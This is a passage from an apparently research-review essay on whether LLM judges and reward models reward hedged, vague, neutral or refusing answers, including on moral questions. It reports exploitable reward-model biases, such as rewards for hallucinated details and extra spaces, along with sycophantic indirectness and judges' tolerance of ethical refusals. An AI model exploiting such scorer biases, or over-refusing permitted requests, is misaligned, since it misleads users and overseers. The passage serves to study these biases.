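The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, such as converting seconds to milliseconds, each with one right and one wrong response. The judge is asked to pick the right one and sees the pair in both orders. When only the right response was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so the smaller judge chose the wrong response more often than the right one. When both responses were hedged, accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every judge. Hedging therefore distorts these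 comparisons mainly when only one of the two chatbots does it.

The penalty for expressing doubt can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers alone, it won 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the penalty but didn't eliminate it. All five judges are long out of date and they differed widely, so it isn't safe to assume that current judges impose a penalty of any particular size.

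### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

The EMBER researchers wanted hedges to make no difference to a verdict on correctness. The ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models does give hedges a role, because a score is supposed to show how good an answer is, and warning the reader about a wrong answer is better than stating it flatly:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{hedged right}) \ge r(\text{hedged wrong}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

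Hedging adds nothing useful to an answer that the scorer can recognize as right, so the direct version ranks first. A hedged right answer should still rank above any wrong one, because correctness matters more than tone.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading never reverses this order, because it gives a hedged answer the same mark as a direct one, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticizes such grading because it gives no credit for "I don't know" and so rewards guessing. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain. Under either system, putting "I think" in front of an answer doesn't change the score, so reward models that mark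 it down are adding a penalty that neither system includes.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. Another comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the last is the old OpenAssistant model from Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The more than 27,000 test questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with tempting wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

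Each reward model scored every answer with and without the preface "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The first four columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the hedged wrong answer outscored the same wrong answer stated directly. A scorer with no preference would be at 50%, and one that followed the ranking would be above it. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't.

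| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 9.4 |

In 19 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, the reward model usually preferred the unhedged wrong answer. The Skywork model that led the leaderboard did so on more than 99% of the mathematics questions. The old OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but it was low to begin with.

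The average loss of 22.6 points was enough to reverse the most important ranking, that of right answers over wrong ones. In 15 of the 20 combinations, a hedged right answer lost to a direct wrong answer more often than it won. Training a policy on these scores would therefore reward it more for direct wrong answers than for hedged right ones.

Reward models mostly scored uncertain answers no more leniently on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Fein and colleagues compared questions on which a reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly with those on which it hadn't. On MMLU, the leading Skywork model preferred the direct version of the right answer to the uncertain one 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second.

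The one exception in the table is the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version of the right answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't, which is roughly what a good scorer would do. On school mathematics, the same model preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both groups. Nobody has explained the difference. Doubt may be more normal in answers to trivia questions than in answers to sums, and the training data may have reflected this. Because the same phrase and the same reward model gave opposite results on two kinds of factual question, it would be rash to extend either result to moral questions.

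Fein and colleagues report only one figure for all 57 MMLU subjects. Separate results for two of them, moral disputes and moral scenarios, could provide a first look at moral questions, which are a small part of the benchmark. Fein and colleagues also found that adjusting the reward models' internal representations removes most of the penalty for uncertainty.

### Doubt or extra words

The preface in Fein and colleagues' test adds seven words to what may be a very short answer. When the same study used a language model to pad correct answers to mathematics problems, it found that the Skywork models and the Allen Institute's model also tend to penalize long answers. Some of the apparent penalty for doubt could therefore be a penalty for length. The experiment didn't include a preface of the same length that expressed no doubt, which would have settled this.

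Other results suggest that length is only part of the explanation. The OpenAssistant model has the opposite bias and favors longer answers. When the right answer was padded, the model preferred it to a wrong one 83.7% of the time, up from 49.5%. Yet it still gave lower scores to answers with the doubtful preface.

Expressions of certainty also add words, so they offer another comparison. In EMBER's instruction-following test, adding certainty to the right response alone lowered the five judges' accuracy by 2.4 to 9.6 points. Adding doubt lowered it by 5.0 to 30.2 points, and the drop was at least twice as large as the drop from certainty for every judge. Zhou and colleagues' reward model likewise scored plain openings highest, certain ones next and uncertain ones lowest. These scorers therefore seem to penalize unnecessary comments about confidence, but they penalize doubt much more.

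### From trivia to the locked fire exits

These experiments tested short, mostly strong first-person hedges on questions with a known answer. They don't show that scorers prefer direct answers in general, or that moral equivocation must come from something other than the scorers.

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were willing to rely on an answer that began "I think it's" 44% of the time, but on one that began "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" only 8% of the time. Fein and colleagues' preface contains both "I'm not entirely sure" and "I think", and many of the phrases in EMBER express serious doubt. A reward model that penalizes these might not penalize a milder phrase, as in "I think the foreman was wrong".

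None of these experiments tested caveats, such as the one about the owner's share of the blame. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their study mostly covers tasks with verifiable answers.

Their ranking also has no place for a both-sides answer, because it compares right and wrong claims, with and without a hedge, and a both-sides answer makes neither. On a contested question like assisted dying, there may be no agreed right answer. The foreman's case does have one, so under their ranking "The foreman was wrong" should score higher than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the foreman was wrong", and both should score higher than any defense of the locked exits.

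A scorer that penalizes only expressions of self-doubt might not discourage equivocation, because it would not lower the score of an answer for saying "There are two sides to this." A policy trained with such a scorer could drop "I'm not sure" from its answers about the foreman and still never say that he was wrong.

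## Experiments in which hedged, vague or neutral wording raises the score

In some experiments, softer, vaguer or more neutral answers scored higher than the answers they replaced. Most of this evidence comes from factual questions, including questions about images and research topics. The rest comes from requests for a chatbot's opinion on contested political questions. None of it comes from settled moral questions like the foreman's.

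### Softened answers about images

Liang and colleagues softened answers about images with fixed rules instead of a rewriting model, which could have improved the answers in other ways. The answers came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that accepts images, and responded to 96 questions from MMHal-Bench, which tests whether a model hallucinates by describing things that aren't in the picture. Eight rules softened plain statements, for example by changing "I can see" to "I can observe what appears to be". The researchers also added a stock opening to any answer that lacked a similar one, and a closing filler sentence, one of five, to every answer.

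Three LLM judges then scored both versions of every answer with the benchmark's usual prompts. Rounding makes two of the increases look 0.01 too large.

| Judge | Original score | Edited score | Increase | Originals flagged as hallucinated | Edited answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 0.20 | 54 of 96 | 51 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 0.17 | 60 of 96 | 59 of 96 |
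| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 0.17 | 61 of 96 | 58 of 96 |

All three score increases are statistically significant but small. An average increase of 0.17 over 96 answers is equivalent to about 16 answers gaining one point each. The number of flagged answers fell by only one to three per judge, which could easily be due to chance.

In one published example, the original answer is "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." The edited version grows from 10 words to 34, but only four of the added words are hedges. Eight are a stock opening, and twelve are a filler sentence that praises the image for capturing the moment "with clarity" and adds no information about the bench. A judge that favors longer or more polished answers would give the edited version a higher score even if it ignored the hedges. Because the edits follow fixed rules, it would be easy to score a version with only the hedges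 added.

Even if the hedges did raise the scores, the judges may have been right to reward them. The judges flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as hallucinated. If a picture contains no bottle, "there appears to be a bottle" is wrong, but arguably less wrong than "there is a bottle". Fein and colleagues' proposed ranking for reward models also puts a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. If Claude Opus 5's whole increase came from the 60 answers it had flagged, they would have gained about 0.27 points each on average, which is reasonable for a softened mistake. Higher scores for softened answers that were already right would be much better evidence of bias, but the published averages combine right and wrong answers.

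GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to favor cautious wording everywhere. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one. They told it to preserve the content, length and structure. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Boosters, such as "clearly", differed less, with 0.7 per 1,000 words in the cautious versions and 3.2 in the confident ones. Six models, including GPT-5.5, then reviewed the papers, and across the models, confident wording led to better evaluations.

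The results may differ because the paper rewrites kept the length about the same, while the image edits added an opening and a filler sentence. Hedging may also mean something different in a research paper. An author who writes that a method "appears" to work sounds unsure of the evidence, but the same verb is ordinary in a description of a photograph.

The rewritten papers also show how hard it is to soften a claim without changing it. The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. When Vasu and colleagues removed the hedging and boosting phrases before the check, the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935, so the hedges themselves caused part of the apparent change in content.

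### From a judge's labels to a chatbot that hedges

Liang and colleagues also looked for a preference for hedges in VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, rated 12 models' answers to questions about images. They kept only pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in length by at most 15%.

The chosen answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The ratio for individual phrases ranged from 1.15 for "might be" to 1.85 for "appears to be". The totals differed mainly because the chosen answers had more hedges each, since the share with at least one hedge was similar, at 60.6% of chosen answers and 55.5% of rejected ones.

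Some of these phrases also draw a conclusion from the picture, as in "The wet pavement suggests that it has rained", and a rater might prefer an answer that does this. "Suggests", "indicates" and their variants account for 39% of the extra hedges in the chosen answers. But the ratio is still 1.44 without them, so they don't fully explain the pattern.

This is a correlation between wording and choice, and GPT-4V may have chosen the hedged answers for other reasons, such as their describing the pictures more accurately. Liang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They relabeled answers from the same pool with their own score, which measures how much of an answer's content also appears in the model's internal representation of the image. Under those labels, chosen answers had 3,032 hedges and rejected ones 2,977, a ratio of 1.02. If the score is a good measure of accuracy,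 accuracy doesn't explain GPT-4V's preference.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in the text datasets behind the OpenAssistant reward model, where uncertain wording was slightly more common in rejected texts. The two analyses used different raters, tasks and lists of phrases, so the difference has no single obvious cause.

Liang and colleagues then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs that GPT-4V had rated, and counted the hedges in its answers on three benchmarks:

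| Benchmark | Hedges before training | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

The trained model used 2.3 times as many hedges overall, with "seems to be" becoming 4.1 times as common and "possibly" 1.2 times. The preference for hedging in the labels was slight when measured only by whether an answer contained a hedge, since about 52% of the answers that did were chosen.

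This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge's labels can teach a chatbot to hedge, but it doesn't isolate the labels as the cause. The hedge counts are totals, so they would rise if training made the answers longer. Other models wrote the answers in the training pairs, and LLaVA may have picked up some of their general style. Counting the hedges in the outputs of a model trained on the labels with the 1.02 ratio would show how much hedging appears when the labels don't favor it.

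The extra hedging also came with somewhat better answers. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 35.6% to 32.7% on AMBER and from 52.7% to 43.7% on Object HalBench. GPT-4V's labels evidently contained useful information as well as a bias toward hedges. Training on labels from Liang and colleagues' own score cut the rates much further, to 17.2% and 18.7%, although that model also mentioned fewer of the things in the AMBER pictures.

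### Declared neutrality on political questions

Political questions give a chatbot more reason to sound neutral than image descriptions do. Wang and colleagues included such questions in their search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the leading reward model that Fein and colleagues also tested. They first showed a language model several answers to a prompt, along with their rewards, and asked it which features distinguished the high-scoring ones. In later rounds, they tested these candidate features and generated variations on the most promising.

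For prompts that asked the assistant's opinion of political events or figures, three candidates reached the final test. They were to open with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", to include a "What would change my view" sentence, and to put three spaces between words. The spacing idea came from a typo in one sampled answer.

Each cell below gives results for the three rewriting models. The win rate is how often the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the added feature.

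| Added feature | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Statistically significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of objectivity | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 | Reward model and judge |
| "What would change my view" | +3.08, +1.99, +1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | Reward model only |
| Triple spaces | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Reward model and judge |

The declaration of objectivity met both of the study's conditions for a bias, because the reward model preferred answers with it and the judge mildly preferred answers without it. It raised the reward model's score by 1.27 on average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a rater choosing the version with the declaration 78% of the time. The sentence about changing one's view raised the score by 2.26 on average, which corresponds to about 91%, but the study doesn't count it as a bias because the judge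 had no consistent preference about it.

Neither addition is strictly a hedge, because an answer can declare its objectivity and then take a side. One of the original answers said that a senator accused of misconduct should step aside until the case was resolved, and adding a declaration of objectivity before it would not change that verdict. Other original answers already declined to take a stance, and the declaration would give them a reason for declining. The average effect combines both kinds of answer, so it doesn't show whether the reward model prefers answers without a verdict.

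"What would change my view" is closer to a caveat, because it admits that the view could be wrong. But it also implies that the assistant has a view, so adding it to an evasive answer might raise the score by making the answer seem more committed. A higher score could therefore reflect a preference for openness to correction or for having an opinion. Measuring the sentence's effect separately on answers with and without a verdict could distinguish the two.

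The triple spaces raised the reward about as much as the declaration of objectivity, even though they have nothing to do with politics or neutrality and the judge almost never preferred them. This reward model apparently responds to many superficial changes on these prompts, so an increase of 1.3 is weak evidence that it rewards neutrality. The sentence about changing one's view had a larger effect than the spaces with all three rewriting models.

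Prompts that asked the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory provide a clearer case of a rewarded caveat. Adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress raised the reward by 2.80, 3.20 and 2.46, though the judge's win rates were only 0.21, 0.26 and 0.17. These questions often have a clear factual answer. One original reply said there was "no credible evidence" that a shadow government had stolen an election, and the edit kept that sentence and added the suggestion after it.

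Some of the other original replies to these prompts were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Advice to seek support gives such a reply some content, which could account for part of the increase. The same reward model also didn't reliably reward every kind of caveat. Adding notes on assumptions and edge cases to Python code raised the score by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised it by about 0.9.

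On factual questions, the same reward model heavily penalized "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Expressions of doubt can evidently lower its scores, while statements of neutrality or of what would change the writer's mind can raise them. It is unclear whether the wording or the subject makes the difference, since nobody has tested both sets of phrases on both sets of questions.

### Preferences that the search would miss

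The rule that excluded the sentence about changing one's view would also exclude any fault that the judge and the reward model share. Wang and colleagues have a good reason for using the judge as a substitute for human opinion, though, because it keeps the search from reporting a preference for accuracy as a flaw.

The search applies this test in every round, not just to the final list. Each round drops some of the candidates that the judge favors most, so one such as "presents several perspectives" could disappear early. At the end, the researchers also removed by hand any candidates they didn't consider undesirable to people.

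The search is also unlikely to propose a feature unless it varies among the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting artificial preferences, such as for lists and section headings, and checking whether the first step of the search could find them. It worked best when many of the answers had the feature and many lacked it. If nearly all the sampled answers to a moral question hedge, the search has few direct answers to compare them with.

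These limits matter for the moral dilemmas, which, like 12 of the other topics, produced none of the final candidates. The example prompts include whether it is justifiable to read a partner's messages on suspicion of gaslighting, and whether a parent may hide a GPS tracker on a teenager's phone. People can reasonably disagree about these questions, so the judge might well prefer a balanced answer. Even if balance had been among the final candidates, the result would apply only to contested questions.

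The only effect the study reports on the moral dilemmas is for triple spaces, which raised the reward by 1.30. For questions about made-up events, Wang and colleagues wrote one candidate themselves, "specific hallucinated details", instead of waiting for the search to find it. The details raised the reward by 2.52, and the judge's win rate was 0.16. Researchers could test hedges and both-sides answers on moral questions in the same way, and publish both the reward change and the win rate regardless of which answers the judge preferred.

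### Vague answers to research questions

Bharadwaj and colleagues used human raters in their test of vagueness, which provides a check that doesn't depend on another model's scores. The test covered 100 questions about research on language technology. People had written 78 of them, and the researchers generated the other 22.

GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without explaining any of them. It then rewrote that vague version into a specific one, with instructions to choose the most relevant aspect and go into more depth at about the same length, so the test compares breadth with depth.

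Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time on average. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so this is just distinguishable from an even split. More strikingly, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, while random choices would disagree on about half, whatever people had chosen.

The human raters chose vague answers less often than the reward models did. The paper describes the difference as large but shows the human rate only in a plot. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also preferred vague answers more often than people did. The judges' preferences differed most from those of humans on length and vagueness.

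Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure, if many of the vague answers were divided into labeled parts, as one published example is. The question in that example is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer names two families of language models and explains how developers can train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer covers objectives, data, technology, evaluation, applications and challenges, each with its own label. In a separate test of formatting, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

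The human standard for vagueness also has a weakness. The researchers recruited raters online for the other four features in the study, but the vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors rated those answers themselves. They agreed with one another 85.7% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five features. However, the paper treats vagueness as a fault from the outset, and its authors would probably have recognized the vague versions. Experts are the right people to judge answers about research, but experts with no stake in the result would be better.

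A reply that was vague in the same way about the locked fire exits might mention workplace safety, productivity and the responsibilities of managers without saying whether the foreman was wrong. It would be morally equivocal even though it contained no hedges. But the research questions didn't call for a verdict, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to how a reward model would score such a reply.

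## Judges and reward models on moral and contested questions

No published study appears to test hedging on moral questions while holding the content fixed, or to compare a both-sides answer with a direct verdict on a settled moral question. The second would test moral equivocation more directly. Wang and colleagues probably came closest when they found that a declaration of objectivity raised a reward model's scores, but they tested contested political questions.

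The other evidence from moral and contested questions is indirect, because none of it isolates the hedging.

### Whether reward models can tell right from wrong

A scorer that can't tell whether someone acted wrongly might reasonably prefer a noncommittal answer. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested how well reward models recognize wrongdoing. They turned existing morality datasets into preference pairs and scored them with 27 models. They studied five of these in depth, all of which had done well on RewardBench.

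Each story in Moral Stories, one of the datasets, describes a situation, a person's goal, and two ways to pursue it, each with its consequence. In one, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, so he either buys a new one and brushes his teeth at work or uses his partner's. The researchers didn't show the reward models the norm, which in this story is that people should use only their own toothbrush. The five models preferred the version that followed the norm in 88 to 95% of 1,000 pairs.

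Including the consequences probably makes this task easier. When Jerry buys a toothbrush, a coworker compliments him on his shiny teeth. When he uses his partner's toothbrush, she ends the relationship and kicks him out. A reward model could get this pair right just by preferring happy endings. Scoring the actions without their consequences would show how much that helps.

The same five models averaged 70 to 75% on ETHICS, a collection of five tests based on different approaches to moral philosophy. Guessing would give 50%. The averages combine very different results:

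| Part of ETHICS | What the reward model should prefer | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | The trait that a character shows | 92.9–97.7% |
| Deontology | A reasonable excuse over an unreasonable one | 86.1–94.4% |
| Justice | A reasonable statement over an unreasonable one | 83.5–90.5% |
| Commonsense | An acceptable action over an unacceptable one | 48.3–72.1% |
| Utilitarianism | A more pleasant situation over a less pleasant one | 42.1–56.1% |

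Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced the two poor results largely to the format of the test. In the commonsense part, every prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, but the reply described an action instead of answering the question. About half of the pairs also combined two unrelated texts.

The researchers then compared only pairs of short, nearly identical descriptions and changed the prompt to ask for an example of an acceptable action. Accuracy on the standard questions rose to between 95.9% and 99.6%. Changing only the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy on these pairs from 39.4% to 99.6%. A similar change to the utilitarianism prompt raised accuracy on the standard questions from 42–59% to 69–79%.

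Reward models can therefore often distinguish right from wrong in short, clear cases. If one of them scored the both-sides answer about the foreman higher, the reason would probably not be that it lacked a grasp of ordinary morality.

Reward models do much worse on the long Reddit posts in ETHICS, in which people describe something they did. With the better prompt, a randomly chosen acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one only 58 to 66% of the time, and only 51 to 55% of the time on a harder set of posts. Many moral questions people bring to chatbots are probably more like these posts than like the short descriptions. If a reward model favored noncommittal answers to such questions, it could be because it can't identify who was in the wrong.

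The reward models in these tests also scored actions, excuses and character traits, not a chatbot's verdict on anyone's behavior. A model that prefers a story in which the foreman leaves the exits unlocked could still prefer an essay presenting both sides to "The foreman was wrong." On factual questions, Fein and colleagues found that reward models could recognize a right answer and still score it below a wrong one once a preface expressing doubt was added to it. On moral questions, hedging could similarly raise or lower an answer's score.

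### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which people disagree. Their ten datasets cover moral dilemmas, social customs, public controversies, personal taste, unsolved scientific problems, and stories with more than one plausible explanation. Where they had records of people's answers, they chose questions that had divided people, usually ones on which no answer had more than 70% support.

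Five models took on several roles:

- **Answering:** The model answered the question and could choose a neutral option such as "debatable".
- **Scoring separately:** Another copy of the model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for each of two opposing positions. The judge gave each argument its own score.
- **Choosing between arguments:** The judge saw both arguments together and picked the better one or declared a tie.
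- **Judging a debate:** Two copies argued for three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

Radharapu and colleagues counted a result as neutral if it was a neutral answer, a tie or two identical scores. The table shows the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets with equal weight.

| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Judging a debate | Choosing between arguments |
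|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 36 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | 23 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | 62 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 38 | 13 |
| Average | 70 | 39 | 33 | 6 |

The pattern also holds on the two sets of moral dilemmas, where the models gave neutral answers about 64% of the time but declared a tie between opposing arguments only about 12% of the time.

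When asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o called the question "complex and multifaceted", listed three arguments on each side and concluded that it was a personal decision. When acting as judges, however, models took definite positions on such questions, including in favor of vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds.

The judges had no hedged answer to choose, so these results don't show whether LLM judges prefer direct verdicts to hedged ones. Both arguments took a firm position, and the researchers used another copy of the model as a critic to keep either side from conceding. A judge that picked the case for vegetarianism over the case against it might still have preferred GPT-4o's survey of both sides to either one. Adding that kind of answer as a third option would have tested this.

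Declaring a tie between two arguments is also different from calling a question "debatable". The judges used Zheng and colleagues' prompts to assess the quality of the answers, and a person can believe that a moral question is open and still find one essay about it better than another. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the models often gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken, and declared ties when both sides were well argued. When the judges scored the arguments separately, the two scores differed by only 1.13 points on average. So the fall from 70% to 6% is partly due to the change in the question, and it is hard to say how much is due to a greater willingness to take sides.

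The high neutrality in the answering role also depends on the prompt. When the prompt had no explicit neutral option, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell from 71% to 38%, averaged over the nine reported datasets. On the two sets of moral dilemmas it fell from 84% to 30% and from 73% to 21%.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in stating their preferences, they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. People seldom offer a chatbot a list of answers that includes "debatable", so GPT-4o's lower figures are probably closer to what users would have seen. Those figures still include many neutral answers, but on questions where neutrality may be appropriate.

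The judges' decisiveness could also bias a policy trained on their labels. If a developer used one of these judges to label pairs of opposing answers about assisted dying, the judge would nearly always pick a winner, and the policy would learn to favor that side. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that choosing between two arguments may be a poor way to handle questions without a consensus. But a developer can't simply reward neutrality everywhere, since that would also reward a neutral answer about the foreman.

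### One-word verdicts

Radharapu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", which are about as direct as an answer can be. On one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-4o gave 228 of 258 answers a 1 out of 10 and the other 30 a 2. On the other set, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, 592 of 600 scores were 1. When GPT-4o compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie in 96% of cases on the first set and 99% on the second.

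The main criticism in GPT-4o's explanations was that the answers were too short to be helpful. The 100-word arguments were equally firm and generally received high scores, which suggests that the judge penalized the short answers for their lack of reasons and detail rather than their directness.

People disagree about moral dilemmas, so a judge might give a bare "yes" a low score for being overconfident as well as unhelpful. Scoring "It depends" in the same way would help to separate these two explanations. If that also got a 1, brevity would be enough to explain the low scores.

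One-word answers scored somewhat higher when the task was to choose which of two hypotheses explained a story. Most of them still got a low score of 2 or 3, and GPT-4o declared a tie in only 7% of direct comparisons. Judges may penalize short answers less when the task is clearly to choose between two options.

A fair test of the foreman's case has to include reasons in the direct verdict. If researchers compared "Yes, he was wrong" with a paragraph on both sides, the paragraph might win just because it says more. The two-sentence verdict about workers burning to death would be a fairer match for a both-sides answer, ideally one of the same length.

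A penalty for short answers could still encourage equivocation during training. A policy that learns that longer answers score higher could easily add length by including the opposing side's arguments. This is speculative, since the experiment involved no training, and the policy could equally well add more reasons for its verdict.

### Refusals on ethical grounds

LLM judges seem more tolerant than users of refusals, one kind of noncommittal response. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, studied refusals on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The analysis covers 49,938 comparisons from single-prompt conversations.

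Pasch sorted the answers into five groups using a classifier that was trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers and was 88% accurate. Refusals decline the request, while disclaimers state a concern or limitation but still answer at least in part. Both are split by whether the reason is ethical, such as possible harm, or technical, such as having no access to current news. The fifth group is ordinary answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs of answers that users had voted on.

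The judges declared far fewer ties than the users did, which raised the win rates they gave every kind of answer. The table leaves out ties and shows the percentage of the remaining comparisons each kind of answer won, calculated from Pasch's rounded win and loss rates.

| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 52 | 51 | 52 |
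| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 43 | 47 | 45 |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 14 | 38 | 32 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 26 | 31 | 27 |

Users and GPT-4o disagreed most clearly about ethical refusals, which won 14% of the time with users but 38% with GPT-4o. The differences were much smaller for technical refusals, so the judges weren't simply more lenient toward refusals in general.

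Pasch also adjusted for the length of the answer, its similarity to the prompt and the same features of the competing answer. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Pasch calls the difference between users and judges a "moderation bias" and suspects that it comes from the judges' safety training, but didn't test this.

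Even so, both judges rated ethical refusals well below ordinary answers. A policy trained on their choices would learn to refuse less, though the effect would be weaker than with users' votes. The gap between judges and users doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because the users had made the requests themselves and had reason to be annoyed by a refusal, even if the chatbot was right to decline. Pasch takes no position on whose ratings were better.

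A preference for refusals wouldn't establish a preference for hedged or both-sides answers, because a hedged answer still gives a verdict and a both-sides answer at least discusses the question. The reasons for refusing also differ. A chatbot may decline to explain how to commit a crime because the explanation could hurt someone, but saying that the foreman was wrong to lock the exits wouldn't hurt anyone, so a judge that favors safe answers has no obvious reason to prefer a refusal.

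Ethical disclaimers are closer to caveats, and the judges treated them much as users did. After Pasch's adjustments, a disclaimer reduced a response's chance of winning by about 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. GPT-4o was therefore only slightly more favorable to disclaimers than users were, and Llama was less favorable. A general preference for ethical caution would probably have made both judges clearly more favorable than users.

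This still compares different answers to different prompts, and the classifier will have mislabeled some of the answers. Adding a disclaimer to an otherwise unchanged answer would be a better test, especially on a moral question where the disclaimer has no practical use.

### Indirect language in personal advice

People also ask chatbots for advice about their relationships and their own behavior, where a straight answer may mean telling them that they are at fault. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that eight chatbots used indirect language in an average of 87% of their answers to such requests, compared with 20% for human answers. They counted hedging, expressing uncertainty, and making suggestions instead of telling the person what to do as indirect, so an answer could count as indirect even if it contained a clear moral verdict.

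Cheng and colleagues also found that, in preference data for 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred answers used more indirect language than the rejected ones. This fits with raters favoring hedging, but like Liang and colleagues' hedge counts, it is only a correlation. The preferred answers may also have been kinder or more useful.

Training on a judge's scores can also have the opposite effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained on its own ratings of moral arguments became much more direct.

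The habit may also start before developers use any preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. One test was a later version of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, whose score combines indirectness with other ways of protecting a user's self-image, such as validating their feelings and accepting their assumptions.

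| Model | After training on example answers | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% |

All three models scored high before preference training, which raised only one model's score. The example answers may already have taught them much of this style. But a combined score can stay level if indirectness rises while another component falls, so these figures don't show whether preference training made the models hedge more.

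## What human raters were told and what they chose

A reward model that favors hedged answers may have learned this from the people whose choices trained it. Those choices may not match what the developer wanted or what the written instructions asked for. For example, a developer who wants modest answers to hard questions might tell raters to reward humility, and the raters might then pick hedged answers to easy questions too.

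The studies of human raters covered everyday requests, conversations about values and controversial topics, and moral advice. None asked raters to compare a both-sides answer with a direct verdict on a settled moral question.

### The instructions for InstructGPT

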